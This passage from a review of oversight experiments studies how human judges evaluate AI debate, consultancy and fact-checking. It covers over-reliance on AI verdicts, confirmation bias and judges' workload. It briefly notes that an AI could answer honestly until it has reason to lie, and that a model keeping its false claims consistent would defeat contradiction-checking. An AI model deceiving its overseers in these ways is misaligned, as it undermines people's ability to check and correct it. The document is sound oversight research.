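Some teams asked their judges how they had done the task. Of the 91 people who answered a survey after the single-turn study, 51 said they had used the arguments. Another 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading. Parrish and colleagues had not intended this, and it complicates their result. The arguments may have failed to help partly because nearly a quarter of these judges were not using them. However, judges who mistrusted the arguments were no more or less accurate than the rest.

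Parrish and colleagues changed their two-turn study after surveying its judges. Judges in the first round were more confident than the team had expected, and several said they seldom abstained because they disliked looking indecisive or thought the task was to pick an answer. The team then changed the bonuses so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, up from 60%, and promised that nobody would lose the job for abstaining often. Among judges who had read both rounds of arguments, abstentions rose from 7.1% to 22.0%.

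Questions like these are useful within one experiment but hard to compare across several, because each team writes its own. Standard instruments exist for this purpose. The two studies by Parrish and colleagues, and those by Saunders and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, describe no use of NASA-TLX or any other workload questionnaire. They also don't describe using SAGAT, a situation awareness test in which participants answer factual questions about the current state of a paused task. The main text of Khan and colleagues' paper mentions neither.

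Carro and colleagues asked an attention question about an uncontroversial detail of the topic, which could show whether people had read the debate but not whether they had followed the argument. In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues arranged the writers' tasks to reduce the "cognitive load" of remembering which answer to attack. They did not measure that load, and they used the phrase only for the people writing counter-arguments.

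### One debate per person

Carro and colleagues had each judge decide only one debate, which hides fatigue and also makes it impossible to distinguish a weak judge from an unlucky one. The experiment would give the same results if every judge had a 58% chance of being right as it would if half the judges had an 80% chance and the other half had a 36% chance. In the second case, though, a laboratory could reach 80% by finding the better judges.

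Real judges seem to differ. In the single-turn study, people who did well with the story alone also tended to do well with excerpts and arguments, with a correlation of 0.43. Measuring one person's sensitivity and response criterion requires many verdicts from that person, on both right and wrong answers.

A single verdict also can't show the effect of practice. Judges who completed at least 50 tasks under one condition of the single-turn study improved by about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, and most of the gain came after the first 20. A newcomer's single verdict will therefore tend to underestimate how well an experienced judge performs, though it could just as easily overestimate the performance of a judge who has been working for five hours.

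Experiments with repeated judgments can reveal such changes only if researchers test for them. Rahman and colleagues' judges each judged an average of 8.8 debates of about 11 minutes, for a total of more than an hour and a half. The team's statistical models account for differences between people but not for the order in which each person judged the debates. If the team kept a record of that order, a fairly simple reanalysis could check whether accuracy fell in later debates.

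Khan and colleagues collected far more from each judge, but at a slow pace. After five weeks of trial rounds, judges had four weeks to complete 47 questions. The whole project took over a thousand hours for 6,476 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes each. At that rate, the 47 questions come to about seven hours of judging, which is one day's work for a full-time judge but less than two hours a week over the four weeks.

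## Relying too much or too little on AI advice

Human factors researchers and oversight researchers both want people to follow a machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Too much reliance is harder to define in an oversight experiment, because a judge who knows less than the AI will often do best to follow it.

### Misuse, disuse and trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor a machine carelessly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without considering how this will affect the operator's performance.

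False alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often occur because the designer set the alarm without considering how rare the danger is. The same could happen with an AI critic. Suppose a critic flags 90% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones, and one answer in fifty is flawed. Out of 1,000 answers, it will flag 18 of the 20 flawed ones and 98 of the 980 sound ones, so more than five in six flags are false. A judge might understandably stop reading the flags, and would then lose the help of a critic that catches 90% of flawed answers.

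Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), distinguished trust from reliance, which is a behavior. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. People tend to rely on machines they trust, but an operator may trust a machine and not have time to switch it on. Relying too much and relying too little have both caused problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept relying on a navigation system without noticing that it had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

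Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See add that trust should change noticeably when the machine's ability changes, which they call resolution. They also say it should be specific to each of the machine's functions. The participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment developed specific trust, coming to believe most of the facts the model gave them but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

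According to Lee and See, people base their trust on how well a machine has performed, how it works and what its designers meant it to do. Most users of an AI system can observe only its performance. That may be enough for an autopilot, but an AI that answers honestly until it has a reason to lie will have an excellent record until then, so users can't tell from its record that it would lie.

### Bias and sensible deference

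*Trusting the Tool* (2026) briefly describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A consultancy mainly tests for errors of commission, since the judge always has a claim to accept or reject. Errors of omission also matter in assisted judging, because a judge may check only the flaws on the AI's list. Complacency, a closely related idea, means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works.

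People seem to rely too much on AI advice partly because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes, whatever its source. It can have the opposite effect from automation bias. Confirmation bias can lead a judge who thinks a contract is void to ignore an AI's good argument that it is valid, while automation bias can lead a judge to abandon a well-founded opinion merely because the AI disagrees. The two are hard to tell apart when the AI supplies the belief and the judge then looks for support for it.

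A judge can sensibly defer to an AI without relying on it too much or too little. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the judge knows that the AI is right 75% of the time. A judge with no opinion should become 75% confident in the AI's answer. A judge who was 70% sure of the other answer should now slightly favor the AI's. The judge's odds on the AI's answer were 0.3 to 0.7, and the AI's support triples them, which gives a probability of about 56%. This assumes that the AI is no more error-prone on the questions where the judge disagrees with it.

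A judge who follows a wrong answer may therefore have reasoned well and been unlucky. Jain and colleagues count reliance as excessive when people make more errors with a mistaken AI than they would make unaided. This is sensible to measure, but even a perfectly rational judge's reliance would sometimes count as excessive. An experimenter also has to consider how much the judge gains when the AI is right.

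People do not always over-rely on machines. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that automated risk assessments have at most a very modest influence on judges' decisions. It finds no evidence of over-reliance and cites a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac in which the recommendations lost influence over time. But judges are experts deciding cases in their own field, whereas someone with no medical training who has to judge an answer about surgery has much less knowledge to check the AI's opinion against.

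### What a judge gains by always deferring

Suppose an AI is right with probability r. A judge accepts its right answers with probability a and rejects its wrong ones with probability b. The judge's accuracy is

A = ra + (1 − r)b

A judge who always defers has a = 1 and b = 0, and so is right with probability r. To do better than that, a judge needs

(1 − r)b > r(1 − a)

The judge must reject more wrong answers than right ones. If the AI is right half the time, any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is enough. If it is right 75% of the time, the share of wrong answers the judge rejects must be more than three times the share of right answers they reject.

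The consultancy judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment are a realistic example. They accepted 84% of right answers and rejected 37% of wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same as the AI improved, the judges would compare with pure deference as follows.

| Share of AI answers that are right | Accuracy of always deferring | Accuracy of these judges |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 72% |
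| 90% | 90% | 79% |

In an ordinary consultancy, the AI is wrong 50% of the time, so a judge who always defers does no better than chance. Judges therefore have good reason to resist its advice, and the experiment doesn't show how they would treat an AI they knew was usually right. In an open consultancy where the AI is right 75% of the time, a judge who always defers is also right 75% of the time, so a new protocol has to exceed 75% accuracy to improve on always deferring.

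Gabriel Recchia and colleagues make this argument in *Confirmation bias*. They also give a good reason for the 50% error rate. It gives experimenters equal numbers of cases with wrong and right advice, so they can compare protocols equally well on both. With a 25% error rate, an experiment of the same size has half as many wrong answers for judges to catch.

Besides accuracy, oversight needs ratings that help distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Always deferring is sensible for someone who just wants an answer, but a judge who does so approves everything, so a developer who trains a model on that judge's ratings learns nothing about which answers were bad. At a 25% error rate, the judges in the table would be less accurate than a judge who always defers, but their ratings would carry some information because they reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

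### An early success and its reanalysis

In 2022, before most of the debate experiments, Bowman and colleagues found that people answered questions more accurately after just chatting with a model than either the people or the model did alone. On specialised exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, people alone were right 57.2% of the time. The model was also right 57.2% of the time when asked directly, and 65.6% with the best prompting method the researchers tried. People who could question the model reached 75.4%. On the timed story questions, people alone scored 48.6%, the model at its best 66.9%, and people with the model 76.8%.

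These figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each, but excluded one from each group who scored far above the others without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). They had a reason to exclude these two, because the judges in a sandwiching experiment have to be weaker than the model. They acknowledged that excluding them also made it less likely that the experiment would show cases where the model's help was useless.

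The original researchers thought that people's questioning techniques had probably helped, such as resetting the conversation or asking about individual facts before asking for an answer. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.52 messages, compared with 5.60 for those who got it wrong. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right, and accuracy was highest when people had not consulted the model at all. In their replication with a stronger model, the gap in messages was bigger, at 3.61 against 5.80. On the story questions, conversation length made no difference in either dataset.

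Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. A rough calculation shows how well this could work. If people guess at random among four answers when they don't know, a score of 57.2% means that they know the answer to about 43% of the questions. If they defer on the other 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, their total is

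0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

This is almost exactly the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues observed, and the calculation assumes no skilful questioning. The match may be partly luck, because people can't always tell whether they know an answer, and the model was probably weaker on questions that people found hard. On the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, nearly five points below the observed score, which fits the reanalysis. Participants hadn't read the stories, so they couldn't already know the answers, but they could use the model to find passages and then check them in the text.

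The transcripts do not prove that people deferred to the model, because hard questions could produce both longer conversations and more mistakes however people used it. Since all four participants answered the same 100 exam questions, comparing long and short conversations about the same question would remove much of this ambiguity.

If people did mostly defer, the success will not last, because the strategy works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't. As models come to know more, people will have less to add, and following the strategy will mean deferring every time.

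### Two experiments with an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer alone. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each with the help of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, asked directly, was right on three of the four. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave new probabilities. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

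Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted the model's direct answer every time. After talking to the model, those who had not read the two arguments were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse than 75%. Those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from 75%. The two groups' improvements also did not differ significantly from each other.

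The arguments did seem to make people more sceptical. Those who read them moved less towards the model's answer, and an exploratory analysis found that they were more accurate when the model was wrong. But the model was right three times out of four, so greater scepticism made their stated probabilities less accurate overall, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the other group.

In 72 conversations, the participant finished with the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40 others, the participant got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it said, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that could keep its false claims consistent.

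The second experiment gave people more time, more money and access to the internet. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks for \$17.50 per question. The AI was now GPT-4, whose written answers were right 75% of the time. Participants knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They stated a probability before seeing the AI's answer, another after reading it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

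The guided group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer. In the first of two waves of participants, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse, and in the second the difference disappeared. Guidance made people more hesitant about right answers without making them better at rejecting wrong ones.

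More worryingly, people in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. One participant who had found nothing to contradict a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." People who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in a false answer as they look into it. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, saying that participants treated support for any part of the AI's answer as support for its conclusion.

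A simpler explanation for part of the increase is that people overestimated how much they could learn from 20 minutes of searching. Failing to find an error in an answer about surgery is little evidence that the answer is correct if you wouldn't recognise an error. The experiment also cannot separate confirmation bias from automation bias, since every answer came from an AI. If some participants had seen the same answers attributed to a human expert, a difference between the two groups would have pointed to automation bias.

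The spread of the scores also suggests that people deferred to the AI. If each participant had an independent 75% chance of getting each of the 48 questions right, luck would give their scores a standard deviation of about six percentage points. The unguided group's standard deviation was only four points. Participants must have got many of the same questions right and wrong, as they would if they were following the same adviser. Ten other people who did the research without any AI help averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them, at 89.6% and 87.5%, beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the AI's answers may have lowered the scores of the best researchers and raised those of the worst.

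Recchia and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their null results. They tested two simple forms of help on questions with two answers, not a full debate with several rounds. Their judges were not experts, and some may not have tried very hard. Human experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 items that GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of those research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer, so better guidance might have worked. The researchers also suspect that the guidance added to participants' cognitive load. They designed the second experiment to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions out of 48, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

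Recchia and colleagues' version of open consultancy was also easier to beat than the one Roger proposed, because nobody had trained the model to be convincing. Even so, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight protocol had done better than judges who had a frontier model as an open consultant.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues had more success by changing which cases people judged and what the AI showed them. Their raters judged whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. On 1,918 sentences, an AI fact-checker that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. By the earlier arithmetic, people reviewing all the AI's verdicts would have found it very hard to improve on them.

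So Jain and colleagues gave people only the cases in which the AI's confidence was low. They ran the fact-checker up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3%. Using people's votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people decided only about 15% of the cases.

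The team then tested nine ways of presenting the AI's work, each with a different group of raters. The full display contained the AI's search results, quotations from web pages as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, its verdict and its confidence. Other versions left some of these out. One showed two complete analyses arguing for opposite verdicts, like a one-round debate. The team warned all participants who had AI help that it could be misleading.

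Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its overall verdict with its evidence and reasoning, whether or not they also saw its confidence, and when they saw only the verdict and confidence. The verdict alone did not have a statistically significant effect. The best display showed only the search results and quoted evidence, so raters had to reach their own conclusion. These results are for individual raters on the 280 difficult sentences. The 45% figure is calculated from the others in its row.

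| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The reasoning and verdict helped a great deal when the AI was right and did nearly as much harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that earlier research on monitoring had found the same kind of effect, in which a decision aid changes people's response criterion but not their sensitivity.

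The table allows a rough estimate of d′, the usual measure of sensitivity. It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right verdicts that raters agreed with, F is the share of wrong verdicts they agreed with, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Unaided raters, who could not see the verdicts, score about 0.85. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict score 0.95, and those who saw only the evidence score 1.18. The figures are rough because they pool many people, but they suggest that the verdict mostly made raters more willing to agree, while the evidence alone made them better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

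One likely reason is that evidence is easy to check. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's output is easier than solving the problem alone. A rater can quickly see whether a quotation supports a sentence, but an explanation of why the sentence is accurate takes longer to check, and accepting it is easier than redoing the reasoning.

The debate display didn't cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right. Raters who saw it were correct 64.9% of the time, slightly but not significantly less often than those with no help. Jain and colleagues note that it had twice as much text as the next longest display and that people may have ignored it, which would be a case of disuse. They also hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides, so this was not a strong test of debate.

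Paying people to be accurate did not stop them from over-relying on AI. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it. Recchia and colleagues offered \$15 for each correct answer in their second wave, and people still became more confident in wrong answers after research. This suggests that lack of effort was not the only cause of over-reliance.

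### When the raters had practised

To see how much the evidence display could add to the combined system, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with it and again took a majority vote on the 280 sentences. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, up from 89.3% when people had no help. But this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the raters were more experienced than those who had worked without help. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could explain part of the gain.

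A later round with the same pool of raters suggests that practice helped. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences in that round, up from 75.1%, even though the team discarded each person's later ratings within a round. The combined system reached 90.3% without help for the raters and 90.5% with the evidence display. About half of the earlier two-point gain may therefore have come from practice, but the comparison is approximate because the rounds differed in how many people rated each sentence.

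Practised raters did worse with the full display than unaided. On the difficult sentences, those who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those with no help. The AI had not changed, but the raters' own judgment had improved, so following the AI now lowered their accuracy. A laboratory that chose a display by testing it on newcomers, as most oversight experiments would, could find a few months later that the display was making its raters less accurate.

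## Mental workload and the cost of judging

Two judges can reach the same correct verdict with very different amounts of effort, and accuracy figures don't capture the difference. Human factors researchers study this difference as workload. At least two oversight teams have suggested that the effort of judging affected their results, but neither measured that effort.

### Difficulty, time and fatigue

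*Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) defined workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance. Workload differs from task difficulty because it also depends on who does the task and under what conditions. For example, checking the same claims in a debate over a contract clause takes less effort for a lawyer than for a novice.

Hart and Staveland analysed 3,461 sets of ratings from 16 experiments, which ranged from memory tests to flight simulations. Ratings of difficulty accounted for 69% of the variation in overall workload, ratings of time pressure for 36% and ratings of fatigue for 16%. The figure for fatigue is probably low because most of the experimenters varied the order of their conditions, so tiredness affected each condition about equally, which does not happen over a judge's working day.

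Time taken is a poor measure of mental workload. A judge may spend ten minutes on a debate because it is hard to follow, because the job pays by the hour, or because the debate is interesting.

Oversight researchers more often use the term "cognitive load". *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) traces it to educational psychology, where researchers study how learning materials strain a student's limited working memory. These researchers distinguish intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the topic, from extraneous load, which comes from how the topic is presented. In a debate, the number of steps in an argument adds intrinsic load, while having to scroll back for a quotation adds extraneous load, which a designer can remove without simplifying the question.

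Workload also changes what people do. Hart and Staveland warned that people who think a task is overloading them may drop parts of it, respond hastily or settle for a lower standard, even if the task is objectively easy. A judge who feels overloaded might skim one debater's speech or end the debate early.

### How NASA-TLX works

Hart and Staveland's questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), has six scales. After a task, a person marks a rating for each scale on a line divided into 20 equal intervals, and the experimenter converts each mark to a number from 0 to 100. The person also sees all 15 pairs of scale names and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5.

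The table shows how this would work for an invented judge who has just finished a difficult consultancy.

| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and remembering the task took | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace felt | 40 | 1 | 40 |
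| Performance | How well the person did, from good (0) to poor (100) | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work to do that well | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | How discouraged, irritated or stressed the person felt | 65 | 4 | 260 |
| Total | | | 15 | 1,010 |

The workload score is the weighted total divided by the sum of the weights:

1,010 / 15 ≈ 67

The unweighted average of the six ratings is 52. It is lower than the weighted score mostly because it includes the low rating for physical demand, which has no weight for someone reading at a desk.

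Hart and Staveland introduced weights because people mean different things by workload. Some think mainly of time pressure, others of frustration. In their data, scores weighted by each person's own priorities varied about 20% less between people than a single rating of overall workload. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the weighted score with a plain average. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Many researchers now skip the 15 pairwise comparisons used to set the weights, which seems reasonable for judges, since physical demand will be close to zero under every protocol.

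A workload score of 67 means little on its own. Hart thought researchers were still a long way from defining a useful "redline", a score above which workload is too high whatever the task, though a pooled analysis of the hundreds of existing studies might make one possible. Scores are more useful for comparing tasks, for example when the same judge gives consultancy 67 and debate 45. Even then, what the judge did just beforehand can affect the rating, so the experimenter has to vary the order of the tasks.

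The questionnaire has no scale for fatigue. An earlier version had one, but NASA dropped it as irrelevant to workload, based on experiments that had mostly balanced out the effects of fatigue. A researcher studying a full day of judging would have to add a question about fatigue.

### Measuring workload without asking

Researchers can gauge a person's spare mental capacity by how well they do a second task at the same time. A judge might read a debate while pressing a key whenever a tone sounds, and slower responses would suggest that the debate was taking up more of the judge's attention. Kuo and colleagues point out that the second task can add to the workload. This is a serious drawback for a debate experiment, because a judge who is listening for tones may miss an argument.

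Physiological measures include heart activity, pupil size, eye movements and brain signals. They don't interrupt the judge, but they need special equipment, and researchers disagree about which signals are most reliable. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites laboratory systems that estimate load with more than 90% accuracy. These systems rely on eye trackers and body-worn sensors, which a submarine crew would struggle to use on watch.

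Conklin and colleagues consider a submarine sailor who must review an AI's step-by-step explanations of security alerts, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. They propose estimating the sailor's load from data the submarine already records. The system would treat load as high if, for example, the crew was tracking more than 15 other vessels or had manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. It would then hold back the least important alerts. They have not yet tested whether these conditions predict worse reviewing. An oversight laboratory could similarly estimate a judge's load from its own records, such as transcript length or the number of points a debater has left unanswered.

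Accuracy is another possible sign of workload, but an unreliable one. When a task becomes harder, a conscientious person may work harder and stay just as accurate, so only workload changes. Someone else may give up on the hard parts, so accuracy falls and workload barely changes. Hart also notes that monitoring tasks can look undemanding but feel like very hard work because they are boring. An experimenter who records both accuracy and workload can tell some of these cases apart.

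### Objections to the questionnaire

Nearly 10% of the papers at the CHI conference in 2024 used NASA-TLX, according to Kuo and colleagues. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) worry about how widely it is used. They cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload, and quote two other researchers as saying that "nobody seems to know what mental workload is".

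A deeper objection is that workload may not be a single thing. If it is a real state that we can only observe indirectly, different measures of it should rise and fall together, but several studies have found that they don't. If workload is instead just a name for whatever a particular scale measures, we can't infer from a NASA-TLX score what another scale would have shown. Babaei and colleagues compared NASA-TLX with a newer questionnaire on a typical computing task. They found little evidence that the two agreed, or that either was sensitive to the differences that researchers in their field care about.

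Users also complain that the six scales are correlated, so they may not be six separate measurements. Hart answers that the scales all measure aspects of the same underlying thing, but Babaei and colleagues doubt that they do.

These are good reasons not to treat the score like a thermometer reading, but weaker reasons not to ask judges about effort at all. If judges consistently say that one protocol was more frustrating and took more effort than another, an experimenter has learned something useful, whether or not their answers together measure a single quantity called workload. It would be sensible to report each scale as well as the total, and to check first that the scales respond to an obvious change, such as doubling the length of a debate.

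Researchers who use AI judges may also want a model to fill in the workload questionnaire. Kuo and colleagues tested this by comparing a model's ratings with those of 162 people. The tasks were email, online shopping and conversations with an AI agent, and none involved judging an argument. The model's ratings were closest to people's when it played a particular kind of person and carried out the task itself. Even then, the sources of workload that raised its ratings differed from those that raised people's.

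### Nineteen people and 413 sessions

The debate experiment by Michael and colleagues came closest to treating effort as part of the result. They hired 19 people to act as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. The judges were always human, while the debaters and consultants were human in some sessions and GPT-4 in others.

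| Setting | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Information gained per round | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 bits | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 bits | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 bits | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 bits | −1.16 |

Information here means the average increase in the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave the correct answer. Judges averaged better than −1, the score they could have had by stopping immediately at 50%, only in human debates.

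Judges were ten percentage points more accurate with human debate than with human consultancy, a difference that was barely statistically significant both before and after the team allowed for differences between judges. Accuracy in human debates was not far below the ceiling, which the team put at about 92.5% because some questions were faulty or ambiguous. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at misleading judges, who were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). This probably explains why AI consultancy did as well as AI debate.

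The team then examined every human debate and consultancy in which the judge was wrong and tagged the causes. A session could have several tags.

| Cause of the mistake | Mistaken debates | Mistaken consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater or consultant failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument for the right answer ("judge inattentiveness") | 38% | 20% |
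| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge stopped just after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| Session was hard to follow even for an attentive judge | 4% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | n/a | 52% |

The percentages come from small samples. Judges got roughly 25 debates and 25 consultancies wrong, so "judge inattentiveness" applies to about nine debates, and stopping after one round applies to about six.

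The tag for inattentiveness also covers several problems, since a judge may miss a clear argument through carelessness, tiredness or having too much else to keep in mind. The people assigning the tags knew the right answer, which can make an argument look clearer than it did at the time. They tagged only mistaken verdicts, so they did not count lapses that a judge recovered from. In one published debate, about why a Russian spy sold weapons to Cubans, the judge complained that a debater's evidence did not mention arms, although it did. On the next turn the judge apologised, writing "not sure where I was mentally last week", and later chose the right answer with 99% confidence. The remark also shows that some debates continued over several days, so a judge might have had to pick up the argument after a long gap.

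Michael and colleagues did a lot to make judging easier. Their screen listed the debaters' quotations in story order, which helped judges see how the quotations fitted together. The team also let judges ask questions, because judges in the pilot had found debates confusing without them. After each session, judges filled in a form about the clarity of the arguments, the quality of the evidence and the soundness of their own reasoning, among other things. The form had no question about effort, time pressure or tiredness. The team's advice for consultancies included a tip to hide frustration, so frustration was evidently common enough to matter.

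Adding NASA-TLX to this form would have caused another problem, because judges filled in the form after learning the right answer. Those who had just found out they were wrong would probably have rated their performance as poor and their frustration as high. The workload questions would have had to come before judges learned the answer.

The only evidence about workload is the judges' informal remark that human consultancies were harder to judge because they didn't know whether the consultant was lying or hiding something. This is plausible, but the team reported no ratings, and some of the judges were researchers on the project. The judges also had more practice with debates, since the team introduced consultancy only in June, so some of the extra difficulty may have decreased with time.

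### When it makes sense to stop early

Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, log₂(p) minus 0.05 for each extra round, makes another round worthwhile only if it is likely to gain the judge more than 0.05 points. For a judge who gives one answer probability p and is right that often, the expected score before the deduction is

E(p) = p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A calibrated judge's expected log score (base 2) is about −0.47 at 90% confidence and about −0.40 at 92%. The gain of 0.067 exceeds the 0.05 deduction for another round, so the round is worthwhile even if it raises confidence by only those two points. Michael and colleagues chose the size of the deduction partly on this reasoning, but their judges often stopped too early. They suggest that they may have failed to account for the time and effort of judging another round.

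Suppose that the effort of another round is worth c points to the judge. Continuing then makes sense only if

gain > 0.05 + c

With a gain of 0.067, it is rational for the judge to stop early if the effort, c, is more than 0.017, only a third of the official deduction.

This calculation is slightly too simple, because a judge who knew that the next round would raise their confidence to 92% should already be at 92%. In reality a round can also lower it. Suppose a judge at 90% thinks there are eight chances in nine that the next round will raise this to 95%, and one in nine that it will reveal a serious problem and drop it to 50%. These average out at 90%, as they should. The expected score after the round is

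(8/9) × (−0.286) + (1/9) × (−1) ≈ −0.37

The gain is about 0.10, and the judge should continue unless c is more than about 0.05. Stopping therefore makes sense only if the effort weighs about as much as the official deduction. Most of the value comes from the chance of discovering a mistake, which a tired judge can easily neglect.

Judges may stop early because they are overconfident, as well as because judging takes effort. In human debates, judges who said they were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. A judge who feels 97% sure would expect to gain only 0.19 points even from a round that settled the question completely, so a round that is likely to settle less than about a quarter of the remaining doubt doesn't seem worth having. If the judge is really right 88% of the time, another round could gain them much more. Workload ratings would help to separate the two explanations,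 because overconfident judges should report that the debate was easy.

The consultancies are a problem for the effort explanation because judges continued them for an average of 4.0 rounds, compared with 2.7 in debates, even though a typical round earned them 0.01 points and carried a penalty of 0.05. If consultancies were harder to judge, each round should have taken more effort and judges should have stopped sooner. Perhaps they kept hoping to catch the consultant in a lie. They were also paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry. The number of rounds is a bad measure of workload because it also depends on how much the judge hopes to learn from the next one.

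Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait at least one more round after the first, or after changing sides, or rewarding correct verdicts more generously. If judges stop too soon because they are overconfident, a compulsory round could work well, because it gives the other debater a chance to show them what they have missed. A judge who stopped because they were tired might not read the extra round properly. A bigger reward might persuade that judge to carry on, but it would make the job more tiring.

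### Guidance that may have been too much

The other team to mention workload was Recchia and colleagues, whose AI-written research questions did not help people check an AI's answers. One explanation they offer in *Confirmation bias* is that the questions added to people's cognitive load by dividing their attention between thinking for themselves and working through the list. The instructions told participants to follow only the suggestions that seemed useful, but some may have gone through them mechanically.

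For one translation into Lojban, the AI's answer depended on whether a word meant "cry" or "scream". Of the six suggested questions, the first two were about that word, and the other four asked about the rest of the sentence, possible alternative translations and idioms. Someone who knew no Lojban and had about 20 minutes would have had to decide which questions to pursue, look up the answers, and still remember what the AI had claimed.

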